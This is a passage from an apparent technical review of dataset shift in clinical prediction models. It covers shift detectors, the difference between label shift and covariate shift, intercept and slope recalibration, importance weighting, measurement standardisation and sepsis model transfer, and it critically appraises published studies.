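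More elaborate detectors have the same limit. Lu and Ishwaran note that their score for a new patient depends only on that patient's inputs, so two hospitals with the same P(X) get the same distribution of scores even if P(Y|X) differs. The same is true of predicted risks, SHAP values and an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which are also calculated from the inputs.

Pure concept shift is an extreme case. If the inputs also differ, a detector may raise an alarm at a site where the risks have changed, but the alarm does not measure the change in risk.

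Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend treating shift and performance as separate questions, each with its own test. They write about changes after a model enters use, but the same tests can compare two sites. The null hypotheses are

- no shift in the inputs: P_source(X) = P_target(X)
- no important loss of performance: M_source − M_target ≤ τ

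where M is a performance measure and τ is the largest fall that users would accept. Dolin and colleagues add that covariate shift tests assume a stable P(Y|X), which people usually can't verify. They also cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment.

The performance test needs outcomes, though not always many. At D, the risk for people with a high HbA1c is 30% instead of the predicted 20%. A clinic that followed up about 140 such people would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

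### Alarms at benign shifts

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 standard detectors on 14 datasets. The prediction models were TabPFN and TabICL, neural networks that other researchers had pretrained on millions of artificial tables. Given a table of source patients with known outcomes, these networks predict outcomes for new patients without further training.

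The team set each detector to raise an alarm 5% of the time when there was no shift, then applied it to batches of 128 shifted cases. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, which happened in seven of the 14 datasets. In five of the seven datasets where the shift was not harmful, most of the standard detectors still raised an alarm more than half of the time.

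| Dataset | Change in accuracy (points) | Detectors that raised an alarm in most tests |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 | 13 of 15 |
| Diabetes Readmission | +2.3 | 11 of 15 |
| Credit Default | −2.8 | 9 of 15 |
| Bank Marketing | −4.4 | 15 of 15 |
| CelebA | −4.5 | 8 of 14 |

Some of these alarms may be more justified than they seem. The 4.8-point limit reflects the size of change that 1,280 test cases can distinguish from chance, not the size that would matter to people using the predictions, and the results for Bank Marketing and CelebA fall just below it. Accuracy can also rise while predicted risks become wrong, as would happen with the toy diabetes model if the disease became rarer among people with the same inputs.

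*Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) gives a clearer example because it measures discrimination and keeps prevalence fixed. It tests PathGen-CLIP, a model that compares a microscope image with short descriptions of tumour and normal tissue. Three hospitals that used the same type of scanner served as the reference. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of two other hospitals, each with a different scanner. Half of the images contained tumours.

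| | Hamamatsu scanner | Philips scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Input shift, Wasserstein distance | about 25 times normal variation | about 25 times normal variation |
| Input shift, Mahalanobis distance | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in AUROC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

Both sites differed greatly from the reference hospitals, but the model ranked images much less accurately at only one of them. The harmless shift was twice as large as the harmful one, as measured by the Mahalanobis distance.

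The confidence index in the last row is Guan and Zhou's proposed remedy. It needs no outcomes, and it is twice the average distance between the predicted probability and 50%:

(2/n) × Σᵢ |pᵢ − 0.5|

The measure is 0 if every prediction is 50% and 1 if every prediction is 0% or 100%. It fell at the hospital where the AUROC fell and rose at the one where the AUROC rose slightly. However, each hospital's 20 batches came from a single scanner, so the 40 batches amount to only two comparisons.

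The index can also mislead. For the toy diabetes model, it rises from 0.85 at A to 0.92 at B because more people at B have a predicted risk of 2%, which is far from 50% and so counts as confident. Yet the AUROC falls from 0.776 to 0.722. At D the index is 0.85, the same as at A, although the predictions are wrong.

Input shift sometimes accompanies a change in performance. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, trained models to predict deaths at a Boston hospital in each year from 2008 to 2019, and tested every model on every year. They grouped the years by the data and by how well the models performed, and both methods separated the years before the hospital adopted a new version of the International Classification of Diseases from the years after. This is mainly evidence about one change of coding system, and their analysis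 of concept shift used recorded deaths, the outcome the models were predicting.

### Comparing SHAP values between sites

One way to avoid irrelevant alarms is to compare how a model uses the inputs at each site, instead of comparing the inputs themselves. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) does this with SHAP values.

Their detector works as follows:

1. Train the prediction model on source data.
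2. Calculate SHAP values for source patients who weren't in the training data, and for patients at the target site.
3. Train a second model, usually a logistic regression, to tell from the SHAP values which site a patient came from.
4. Measure the second model's AUROC on patients it wasn't trained on. A value near 0.5 means that the SHAP values have about the same distribution at both sites.

The coefficients of the second model also show which inputs drive the difference.

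An input that the model ignores has a SHAP value of zero for everyone, so monitoring SHAP values will not detect a shift in it. Mougan and colleagues confirmed this by adding 1 to an irrelevant input in 50,000 artificial cases. An ordinary test detected the change in the input, but the SHAP values and predictions did not change detectably.

Another example from the same paper has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, that are uncorrelated at the source and have a correlation of 0.2 at the target. The outcome is their product plus a little noise. Each input has the same distribution at both sites, so testing them one at a time detects no shift (p = 0.33 and 0.60). Tests on the SHAP values do detect it, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰.

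If the model has learned the product X₁X₂ exactly, knowing only one input at the source does not help predict the average outcome, because the other input is equally likely to be positive or negative. SHAP therefore splits the prediction equally, giving each input X₁X₂/2. The average of X₁X₂ is 0 at the source and 0.2 at the target, so each input's average SHAP value rises from 0 to 0.1.

The test is sensitive, but the shift it finds is harmless. The outcome is still the product of the inputs plus noise, so this is covariate shift, and a model that has learned the product remains correct. The predictions also rise by 0.2 on average, so the hospital could have noticed the change without SHAP.

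SHAP adds more when changes in the inputs cancel out in the predictions. Suppose a model adds two inputs. At the source site, the first ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 2, and at the target site the ranges are swapped. The predictions have the same distribution at both sites, but the average SHAP value rises by 1 for the first input and falls by 1 for the second. A hospital would want this alarm, because every patient's inputs now lie outside the range of the training data, where the model may not work.

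In a test on real data, Mougan and colleagues trained a model on Californians in 2014 to predict who had a commute of more than 20 minutes. They then compared its SHAP values for that group with those for people in California and elsewhere in 2018. The values differed least for Californians and most for people in Puerto Rico, mainly because of citizenship status. The comparison shows where the model's behaviour changed, but the researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect concept shift or predict a loss of performance.

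### A score based on a random forest

Lu and Ishwaran's detector, OutPro, scores each new patient by how far they lie from comparable training patients. It uses an estimate of the predictive subspace to compare patients only on the inputs that matter for prediction. Lu and Ishwaran developed OutPro mainly for continuous outcomes and survival times.

The method starts with a random forest trained on source patients with known outcomes. Each path through a tree is a rule that picks out a group of training patients, such as "HbA1c above 6%, body mass index above 27 and height above 170 cm".

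The method removes one condition at a time from each rule to find which inputs matter. Removing the height condition adds shorter people to the group but hardly changes its outcomes, so height gets a low priority. Removing the HbA1c condition adds many low-risk people and changes the outcomes a lot, so HbA1c gets a high priority. The method keeps the high-priority inputs as the set S and gives each a weight, w.

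It then looks for training patients who are comparable to the new patient. It takes every rule that the new patient satisfies, removes the condition on each input in S in turn, and counts how often each training patient falls into the enlarged group. If nₛ is the count after removing the condition on input s, n is the total, and pₛ = nₛ/n, the training patient's closeness is

W = n × Σₛ pₛ(1 − pₛ)

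Suppose S has three inputs and there is one rule. A training patient who satisfies the whole rule appears in all three enlarged groups, so n is 3, each pₛ is 1/3 and W is 2. A patient who fails only the HbA1c condition appears only in the group enlarged by removing that condition, so n is 1 and W is 0. W is larger for patients who appear often and for several inputs.

Finally, the method takes the K training patients with the highest W, by default a tenth of the training set up to a maximum of 5,000, and averages the new patient's distance from them. One version of the distance is

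D(x, z) = Σₛ wₛ |xₛ − zₛ|

where x is the new patient, z is a training patient, and each input is in standard deviations. Height isn't in S, so an unusually tall patient gets no extra distance for being tall.

Lu and Ishwaran compared OutPro with other detectors on 61 real datasets to which they added artificial anomalies. OutPro ranked best at finding values beyond the observed range and unusual combinations of values. Several standard detectors were better at finding distorted values within that range. On five small sets of gene measurements from cancer patients, OutPro again did best with unusual combinations, but the results for values beyond the range were mixed.

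They also removed parts of the method to see which ones helped. Across the three types of anomaly, the full method had an average rank of 1.84 among five versions, where 1 is best. A version that used the selected inputs but ordinary nearest neighbours averaged 2.33, and one that used ordinary nearest neighbours on all inputs averaged 4.19. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from selecting the right inputs.

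The design of these tests favours OutPro. The researchers altered only the 10% of inputs with the most predictive value, the ones OutPro is meant to concentrate on. They never shifted irrelevant inputs alone, so the tests don't measure how well the method avoids false alarms. They also counted a case as anomalous based on its inputs, regardless of how well a model predicted its outcome.

Lu and Ishwaran's clinical example is hard to interpret for another reason. From the records of 6,142 people who had surgery for oesophageal cancer, they held out patients who had advanced tumours that had spread to the lymph nodes and who had at least a minimum number of nodes removed. As they raised this minimum from 0 to 30, the held-out patients looked less unusual. They take this as support for removing about 30 nodes when surgeons suspect a deeply invasive tumour. But raising the minimum also moves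 similar patients with fewer nodes removed into the training data, which would make the remaining held-out patients look less unusual even if removing nodes had no effect on survival.

### Retraining a model to reverse its own predictions

Nguyen and colleagues designed a detector, CALD, to respond to harmful shifts instead of novelty. It uses a batch of new patients and an "anchor" group of source patients with known outcomes. It briefly retrains the network's last layers to predict the anchor outcomes correctly and to reverse the network's original predictions for the new patients.

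If the new patients resemble the source patients, it is hard to retrain the network to change its predictions for the new patients while keeping them the same for the anchor group. For example, the network can't easily stop predicting diabetes for new patients with a high HbA1c while still predicting it for anchor patients with a high HbA1c. If the new patients are unlike any in the source data, the network can change its predictions for them without affecting the anchor group. Low error on the anchor group after retraining is therefore a sign of shift.

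For a yes-or-no outcome, the retraining minimises

average of −log q(y) over the anchor group + average of −log(1 − q(ŷ)) over the new patients

where q is the probability the network gives to an answer, y is the true outcome and ŷ is the network's original prediction. Write g₁ and g₂ for the gradients of the two parts, which are the directions in which each part rises fastest. A small step of size η changes the error on the anchor group by about

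−η × (|g₁|² + g₁·g₂)

The product g₁·g₂ is usually negative for familiar patients, so the anchor error falls slowly or even rises. For very unfamiliar patients, the product is close to zero and does not slow the fall in anchor error.

To set the alarm, the researchers ran the procedure on 50 batches of source patients and recorded the anchor error each time. A new batch raises an alarm if its anchor error is below the 5th percentile of these values. If the settings are fixed in advance and there is no shift, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%. That guarantee doesn't cover the main results, because the researchers used known shifted data to help choose one setting, the learning rate. They report similar average detection with a fixed learning rate.

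The next table averages their results over the seven harmful and seven benign datasets. MSP is a simple detector that uses the highest probability the network assigns to any answer. GradOrth uses the network's gradients, and D-MMD compares the overall distributions of the two groups.

| Detector | Alarms at harmful shifts | Alarms at benign shifts | Alarms on Diabetes Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
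| D-MMD | 94% | 83% | 100% |
| MSP | 95% | 55% | 36% |
| GradOrth | 76% | 36% | 23% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% | 92% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% | 100% |

CALD with TabICL has the best overall balance in this table, but its lead over MSP is modest. On Diabetes Readmission, the benign dataset closest to hospital use, CALD did much worse than MSP and GradOrth.

Nguyen and colleagues explain that false alarms remain because the anchor error also responds to changes among inputs where the model is right. When P(Y|X) is stable, a change in accuracy depends on how many more people fall among the inputs where the model makes mistakes. Their proof that the method works applies only to extreme shifts, and its condition didn't hold on any of the ten datasets they checked, though the gradients behaved as expected on nine. They exclude pure label shift and concept shift from the method's scope.

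### Monitoring seven hospitals in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tried monitoring a model without outcomes, using records of 143,049 patients from general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals. The model, a neural network for data that arrive over time, predicts every 24 hours whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. It has 91 inputs, including laboratory tests, transfusions and imaging reports.

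Of several detectors first tried on artificial shifts, the best one compared the distributions of the model's predictions for source and target patients. It therefore responds only to input changes that also change the predictions.

Models trained at the five academic hospitals transferred to the two community hospitals, but models trained at the community hospitals did not transfer to the academic ones. The difference in inputs is the same in both directions, so the result must depend partly on the model. The academic hospitals supplied more than twice as many hospital stays, which may have produced models that work for a wider range of patients. Subasri and colleagues suggest that the hospitals may differ because of their locations and because community hospitals admit more people from nursing homes.

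Moving a community model to academic hospitals affected its performance differently by age. For patients aged 65 or over, the AUROC fell by 0.05 and the PRAUC by 0.02. For younger patients, the AUROC rose by 0.07 but the PRAUC fell by 0.26. PRAUC depends on how common the outcome is, so a lower death rate among younger patients at the academic hospitals could explain part of that fall.

In February 2015, two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, but the detector found no shift. The model has 91 inputs, so it may depend too little on troponin for the new test to change its predictions much. The published performance figures cover only the shifts that the detector found, so they don't show whether the lack of an alarm was correct.

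The detector did find shifts at another hospital when doctors changed how often they ordered BNP, a test for heart failure, and D-dimer, a test for blood clots. Both are examples of clinical presence shift, in which the pattern of testing changes even if the patients stay the same. After both changes, the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. After the BNP change, it fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system.

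The researchers found no shift when they compared the whole Covid-19 pandemic period with earlier years. When they compared 14 days at a time, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave. Averaging over a long period can hide a brief shift, and a hospital that checks a new site only once could miss it.

Subasri and colleagues simulated monitoring from March 2019 to August 2020, retraining the model when a shift detector raised an alarm. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best version retrained on the previous 60 days of data and tested 1,000 hospital stays at a time for shift. Longer training made the model overfit and lose what it had learned earlier.

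They report that updating the model raised its AUROC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving it alone. That is hard to believe, because the old model would then have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance, whereas the model's AUROCs for the main groups of diagnoses were between 0.75 and 0.87. The figure may be a misprint. The researchers also seem to have chosen the best settings on the same period they used to measure the gain, which would make it look larger.

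A hospital can raise an alarm about dataset shift without outcome data, but it needs recent outcomes to retrain the model. Once it has enough of them to do so, it can also check directly whether the model's performance has fallen.

### Telling prevalence shift from covariate shift

An alarm is more useful if it comes with a diagnosis. Under label shift, a hospital can work out the new prevalence without any outcomes. At site A, 81% of people with diabetes and 26% of people without it have a high HbA1c. If these shares also hold at C, where 34.1% of everyone has a high HbA1c, the prevalence is

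(34.1% − 25.9%) / (81.1% − 25.9%) = 14.8%

which is correct. At B, the same calculation gives −29%, an impossible figure that rules out pure label shift. But at E, where a different instrument gives many more high readings, it gives 49%, although only 7.4% of people have diabetes. With one yes-or-no input, nothing in the data distinguishes a faulty instrument from an epidemic.

Images contain much more information. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis*, use it to separate prevalence shift (their name for label shift) from covariate shift in chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. Their method compares both the model's outputs and a general numerical description of each image, which comes from a second network trained without any diagnoses:

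1. Test whether the outputs or the image descriptions differ between the reference and new images. If neither does, stop.
2. Estimate how common the disease is in the new images, and resample the reference images to match.
3. Compare the image descriptions again. If they no longer differ, the cause is prevalence shift.
4. If they still differ, there is covariate shift. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, there is prevalence shift as well.

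Using both comparisons matters because each misses shifts that the other detects. When Roschewitz and colleagues changed the proportion of women in the chest X-ray data, comparing the outputs detected less than 5% of the shifts. Comparing the image descriptions detected 85% with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. Comparing the outputs worked much better for changes in prevalence.

With 1,000 images, the full method correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed shifts. With 500 images, it identified 89% of the covariate shifts caused by different scanners or imaging procedures. The researchers created these shifts by resampling existing datasets, so they knew the type of each shift and could control how many things changed at once. Two real hospitals may differ in many more ways, and the method has no category for concept shift.

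The researchers also count any change in the images, including a change of scanner, as covariate shift, without checking whether a given image still carries the same risk. They would presumably apply that label to both of the pathology sites with new scanners, since half of the images at each showed tumours. But the model's AUROC fell by about 0.25 at one site and rose slightly at the other.

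## Which remedy suits which kind of shift?

A correction that fixes a model under one kind of shift can make it worse under another, so a hospital needs some idea of what caused the shift before choosing a remedy. Some shifts need no remedy. For example, the toy diabetes model is already correct at site B, where only the mix of patients differs from site A's.

| What differs | Remedy | What the target site must supply | How the remedy fails |
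|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of patients (covariate shift) | None if the model is right for the target's inputs, otherwise importance weighting | Inputs | Risks differ too, or few source patients resemble the target's |
| Prevalence (label shift) | Adjust the intercept | Outcomes for a modest number of patients | The effects of some inputs differ too |
| Risk at given inputs (concept shift) | Refit the model | Inputs and outcomes for many patients | Too few outcomes |
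| Measurement of an input | Convert or standardise the readings | The same people or samples measured both ways | The patients really do differ |

### Adjusting the intercept

A logistic regression works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Raising the intercept, a, adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds, which multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Label shift changes the true odds in exactly this way, so adjusting the intercept alone can correct for it.

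*Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, a study of stroke patients, describes the procedure. Researchers calculate the original model's log-odds for each target patient, hold them fixed, and estimate a single number to add to all of them so that the predicted number of cases equals the observed number. At site C, where diabetes is twice as common as at A, that number is 0.78.

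| Site C | High HbA1c | Low HbA1c | Predicted cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original risk | 20% | 2% | 81 |
| Original log-odds | −1.39 | −3.89 | |
| Log-odds after adding 0.78 | −0.61 | −3.12 | |
| Adjusted risk | 35% | 4.2% | 148 |

Both adjusted risks are correct. The AUROC stays the same, because adding a constant doesn't change anyone's rank. The method also needs little data. With outcomes for 100 people at C, the standard error of the adjustment is about 0.3, and with 1,000 it is about 0.1.

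Under pure label shift, a hospital could calculate the adjustment from the two sites' prevalences alone, without fitting to outcomes. This is risky if the shift is of another kind. Diabetes is half as common at B as at A, and treating this as label shift would cut the predicted risks to 11% and 1%. The model would then predict 20 cases per 1,000 instead of the true 38. Fitting the intercept to B's outcomes avoids this mistake, because the original model already predicts 38 cases and so the fitted adjustment is zero.

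At site D, the risk at a high HbA1c is 30% instead of 20%, but the risk at a low HbA1c is still 2%. Adjusting the intercept raises the model's predictions to 27.6% and 3.0%. The predicted total is now correct at 104 cases per 1,000, but a hospital that checked only the total would miss that the model still underestimates the risk at a high HbA1c and now overestimates the risk at a low HbA1c by half.

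Real models often need a large adjustment. The American APACHE III-j model, which predicts death in intensive care, overestimated Japanese patients' risk more than twofold until researchers recalibrated it with Japanese data (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*).

In an English example, a model kept ranking patients about equally well even when its predicted risks were off. Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, rebuilt a model of death within five years of diagnosis from the records of 55,593 patients. They tested versions of it on people diagnosed later, in England as a whole, in London and in the North East. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 throughout, but the average error in log-odds ranged from almost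 0 to 0.46. With an error of 0.46, a model could predict a 20% risk when the true risk is 28%. Adjusting the intercept generally brought the average error close to zero. The London and North East patients differed from the training patients in both place and period, so the results don't show how much of the error came from the region.

### Refitting for concept shift

If the effects of the inputs differ between sites, adjusting the intercept alone can't correct the model. Logistic recalibration also multiplies the original log-odds by a slope. A slope below 1 makes predictions less extreme, and a slope above 1 makes them more extreme. This method often helps when the original model was overfitted to a small sample. According to *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, an intercept adjustment is insufficient in that case. But the slope scales the effects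 of all the inputs by the same factor. If only one input has a different effect at the target site, researchers have to re-estimate the coefficients separately.

*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* used data on Chinese patients to apply all three methods to a model that predicts heart and lung complications after lung surgery. The table gives the intercept and three of the model's eight coefficients.

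| | Original | Intercept adjusted | Intercept and slope adjusted | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.465 | −3.119 | −3.412 | −1.914 |
| Age | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| Open chest surgery | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.666 | −0.917 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.204 | 1.543 |
| AUROC | 0.694 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.703 |

The intercept adjustment roughly halves every patient's odds, so a predicted risk of 20% becomes 11.5%. The slope adjustment makes every coefficient about a third larger. Refitting changes the coefficients by different amounts and reverses the sign of the one for open surgery, which now lowers the predicted risk. That reversal could reflect a real difference in which patients get open surgery, or it could be chance. All three versions passed a standard calibration test, and refitting raised the AUROC by only 0.009, far less than its margin of error,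 so there is little reason here to prefer the refitted model.

Refitting needs many more outcomes than the simpler adjustments. Suppose site D follows up 100 people, 30 of whom have a high HbA1c. Their estimated risk has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, nearly as large as the 10-point error that refitting is supposed to correct. There is also a 24% chance that none of the 70 people with a low HbA1c has diabetes, in which case the refitted model would give them a risk of zero. With 1,000 people, the standard error for the high-HbA1c group falls to 2.6 points.

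Published guidance therefore favours the smallest update that fixes the problem. *Learning from drops*, a 2026 review of blood tests for cancer, recommends adjusting the intercept or slope if the model still ranks patients well, and re-estimating coefficients if the effects of the inputs differ substantially. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* adds that errors that vary inconsistently across the range of predicted risk on a calibration plot suggest that a simple adjustment won't be enough.

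The best summary of how these remedies perform comes from research on shift over time, where the same corrections apply. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, screened 4,457 publications and found only 15 clinical studies that had tried a remedy. Calibration had worsened in all 11 studies that checked it, but discrimination had worsened in only 3 of the 12 that checked it. Recalibration restored calibration but often did not improve discrimination, as expected of methods that don't change how patients are ranked. Refitting also improved calibration, but often no more than recalibration did.

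A model already in use can also distort the data used to refit it. Guo and colleagues describe simulations in which a model's false alarms influenced the outcomes that staff later recorded, so the next version was trained on data that reflected those errors. Refitting on all the available data protected against this better than refitting on recent data alone.

### Weighting source patients by their resemblance to the target

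Importance weighting can't correct for differences between sites in the risk of patients with the same inputs, which is probably why it barely helped the readmission models in Boston. In their 2025 study of case-mix correction, Elayan and colleagues use it for a narrower problem, in which the target site has some outcome data of its own but too little to build a model.

Their method trains a logistic regression to estimate the probability that a patient with given inputs belongs to the source or the target. Each source patient then gets the weight

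w = min( P(target | x) / P(source | x) × s/n, 1 )

where s and n are the numbers of source and target patients. Target patients all get a weight of 1, and the final model trains on both groups together. The upper limit of 1 stops the source data from counting as more people than they contain, which would make the model look more precise than it is.

The limit also leaves some of the shift uncorrected. In the move from A to B, the weight for a high HbA1c is still a third, but the limit cuts the weight for a low one from 1.29 to 1. In a sample of 1,000 from A, the weighted counts are 100 high and 700 low, so 12.5% of the weighted group has a high HbA1c, compared with 10% at B.

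To test the method, Elayan and colleagues divided a Swedish registry of 166,394 heart attack patients into artificial source and target groups. Of these patients, 351 (0.21%) had a cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days of discharge. The models predicted this outcome from seven inputs, such as age, kidney function and how well the heart pumps. The researchers calculated that a model would need at least 33,123 patients because the outcome was so rare. A target group of 20,000 was therefore too small, with only about 42 cardiac arrests at the registry's average rate.

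They created the shift by splitting patients by age. In the partial shift, the source patients were 18 to 80 and the target patients 57 to 103. In the complete shift, the source patients were all over 75 and the target patients were 75 or younger. The table shows the calibration slope, the slope that logistic recalibration would apply, so 1 is ideal. The figures are corrected for testing the models on patients used to train them.

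| Shift in age | Target patients | Slope, target data only | Slope, weighted source and target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | 20,000 | below 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Partial | 73,660 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Complete | 20,000 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Complete | 67,678 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Weighting helped when the age groups overlapped and the target data were scarce. When the groups didn't overlap, the source patients' weights were close to zero, so weighting gave the same result as training on the target data alone. In both partial-shift tests, an unweighted model trained on all patients produced the best ranking.

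Elayan and colleagues recommend using the method routinely, on the grounds that it carries no penalty. Their results show a small one, because training on the target data alone gave a better calibration slope when there were enough target patients. The test also favoured weighting, because all the patients came from one national registry with common definitions. The rate of cardiac arrest changed over time, and the researchers accounted for this by giving source and target patients separate intercepts, so part of the method is an intercept adjustment.

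In the 2026 simulation study, Elayan and colleagues tested weighting under other kinds of shift. They generated artificial patients in 2,592 scenarios, 200 times each, varying the inputs, the baseline risk, the effects of the inputs, and combinations of these. They compared weighting with training on the target data alone, adjusting the intercept, and adjusting both the intercept and slope. Adding data from elsewhere generally improved the models. Intercept adjustment did poorly when the inputs' effects differed, and slope adjustment gave unstable calibration. Weighting was the most consistent across scenarios, so they suggest it for sites that don't know which shift they have. Their weighting method again used target outcomes and adjusted for baseline risk, so the result doesn't apply to weighting based on inputs alone.

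### Standardising the measurements

When two instruments give different readings for the same patient, the most direct remedy is to convert the readings before they reach the model. The target site needs some patients or blood samples measured on both instruments to show how one scale maps to the other, but it doesn't need outcome data. If the instruments differ in a more complicated way, as with the two types of eye scanner described earlier, developers can retrain only the part of the model that processes the image.

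Without paired measurements, researchers sometimes standardise each site's readings against a local reference group. Bone density scores work this way:

score = (reading − average in the reference group) / standard deviation in the reference group

Suppose the reference group averages 0.80 g/cm² on one scanner, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a second scanner reads everything 5% higher. A woman who measures 0.70 on the first scanner would measure 0.735 on the second, but her score, the number of standard deviations from the local reference average, would be −1 on both. If the scanners agree and the second site's residents have denser bones, however, this scoring removes a real difference. A woman there who measures 0.735 would get the same score as a woman at the first site with less dense bones.

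Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalizability of Hip Fracture Risk Prediction via Domain Adaptation*, standardised bone density in this way when they moved models from two American studies of older people to UK Biobank. They then trained neural networks to process the American and British data similarly, without using British outcomes, and reported AUROCs of 0.95 for women and 0.88 for men. These figures are very weak evidence because the British groups included only five women and three men who broke a hip, and half of each group went into training, so each AUROC depends on at most three fractures.

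Differences in coding need a similar translation. Two studies in Guo and colleagues' review dealt with a hospital that had changed its record system, so that the same information appeared under new names. Having clinical experts group the old and new items by meaning reduced the loss of discrimination, but mapping the codes automatically did not.

### Five strategies for sepsis models in intensive care

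A hospital often can't tell which kind of shift it has, so it may try several ways of combining its own data with a model from elsewhere. In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) compared such strategies on 216,536 intensive-care stays. The stays came from HiRID (29,698 from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland), MIMIC-IV (63,425 from a Boston hospital) and eICU (123,413 from many American hospitals). Between 4.6% and 6.3% of stays involved sepsis. Three types of neural network used six hours of data at a time to predict sepsis six hours before it began.

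The team first compared 48 inputs that change during a stay, such as vital signs and laboratory results. They calculated each input's average, variance, minimum and maximum for every stay, and counted the inputs for which all four differed between cohorts with p < 0.01. They also counted the inputs that differed by at least half a standard deviation.

| Cohorts compared | Statistically clear difference on all four measures | Medium or large difference |
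|---|---|---|
| HiRID and MIMIC-IV | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| HiRID and eICU | 19 of 48 | 16 of 48 |
| MIMIC-IV and eICU | 29 of 48 | 7 of 48 |

The first column gives the study's headline figure, that 37% to 60% of inputs differed. The two American cohorts differed on the largest share of inputs, but the differences between them were the smallest. They are the two largest cohorts, and with enough patients even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

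The next table gives AUROCs for the convolutional network, generally the best of the three types. It compares an unchanged imported model with models trained on increasing shares of the target's data.

| Target | Imported model | 5% of target data | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiRID | 0.676 from MIMIC-IV, 0.689 from eICU | 0.567 | 0.679 | 0.699 | 0.748 |
| MIMIC-IV | 0.665 from HiRID | 0.523 | 0.686 | 0.751 | 0.750 |
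| eICU | 0.610 from HiRID | 0.624 | 0.630 | 0.679 | 0.702 |

A local model needed 2,400 to 5,000 stays of training data to roughly match an imported one. In HiRID, 2,400 stays included about 150 sepsis cases. Part of the imported model's low score on eICU is not due to the move, since even a model trained on 100,000 eICU stays reached only 0.702.

Besides importing a model unchanged and training only on target data, the team tested these strategies:

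- Fine-tuning starts from the source model and updates only its last layers.
- Retraining starts from the source model and updates every layer.
- Fusion pools the source and target data and trains one model on them.
- Supervised domain adaptation also trains on both sites' data, but penalises the network if its internal representations of the two groups differ.

Domain adaptation minimises

source error + target error + λ × difference between the representations

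where λ sets the strength of the penalty. One version, MMD, compares the overall distributions of the representations, and the other, CORAL, compares how their components vary together. All of these strategies need outcomes from the target site.

| Target stays available for training | Best strategy on average |
|---|---|
| Up to 8,000 | Retraining, followed by fusion |
| 8,000 to 32,000 | Domain adaptation |
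| 32,000 or more | Fusion by AUROC, target data only by precision-recall |

Fine-tuning consistently did worse than the leading strategies, although it is the usual choice in earlier research. With 10% or less of the target data, retraining and fusion beat it by up to 14% in AUROC. With 20% to 50% of that data, domain adaptation improved on both retraining and fine-tuning by 3% to 8%, and its results varied least.

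The warning against fine-tuning doesn't apply to updating all of a model's layers, which many researchers also call fine-tuning. Tranchellini and colleagues call this retraining and found that it worked well, but they also gave it extra protection against overfitting that they didn't give fine-tuning. The advice for hospitals with plentiful data rests on limited evidence, because every test with 32,000 or more target stays used HiRID, the smallest cohort, as the source. A large hospital might gain more from a larger source.

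The ranking of strategies doesn't show what kind of shift separates the cohorts. Tranchellini and colleagues measured only differences in the inputs, and acknowledge that they did not examine concept shift or differences in how sepsis was identified. Retraining on target outcomes can correct for different patients, different risks or different instruments, so its success doesn't show which of these differed. Fine-tuning may have done poorly because the early layers, which process the raw measurements, needed to change, but it is equally possible that updating a few layers gave the network too little freedom.

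One input suggests a measurement problem. Band neutrophils, a type of immature white blood cell, ranged from 0 to 100% in one cohort and from 0 to 10% in the others, perhaps because laboratories report them differently. If so, converting the units would fix that input without retraining. Domain adaptation might hide such a fault, or a real difference between patients. The target outcomes in the formula offer some protection against this if there are enough of them.

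The study also did not measure calibration. Training gave extra weight to sepsis cases, so the networks' outputs would need recalibrating before a doctor could read them as risks.

### Choosing among existing models

A hospital that can't train or update a model may still have several published ones to choose from. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, propose choosing the model whose development patients had the outcome rate closest to the hospital's own. They tested this rule on models that predict whether cancer will return within five years, using patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver at six centres in the United States, Europe and Japan.

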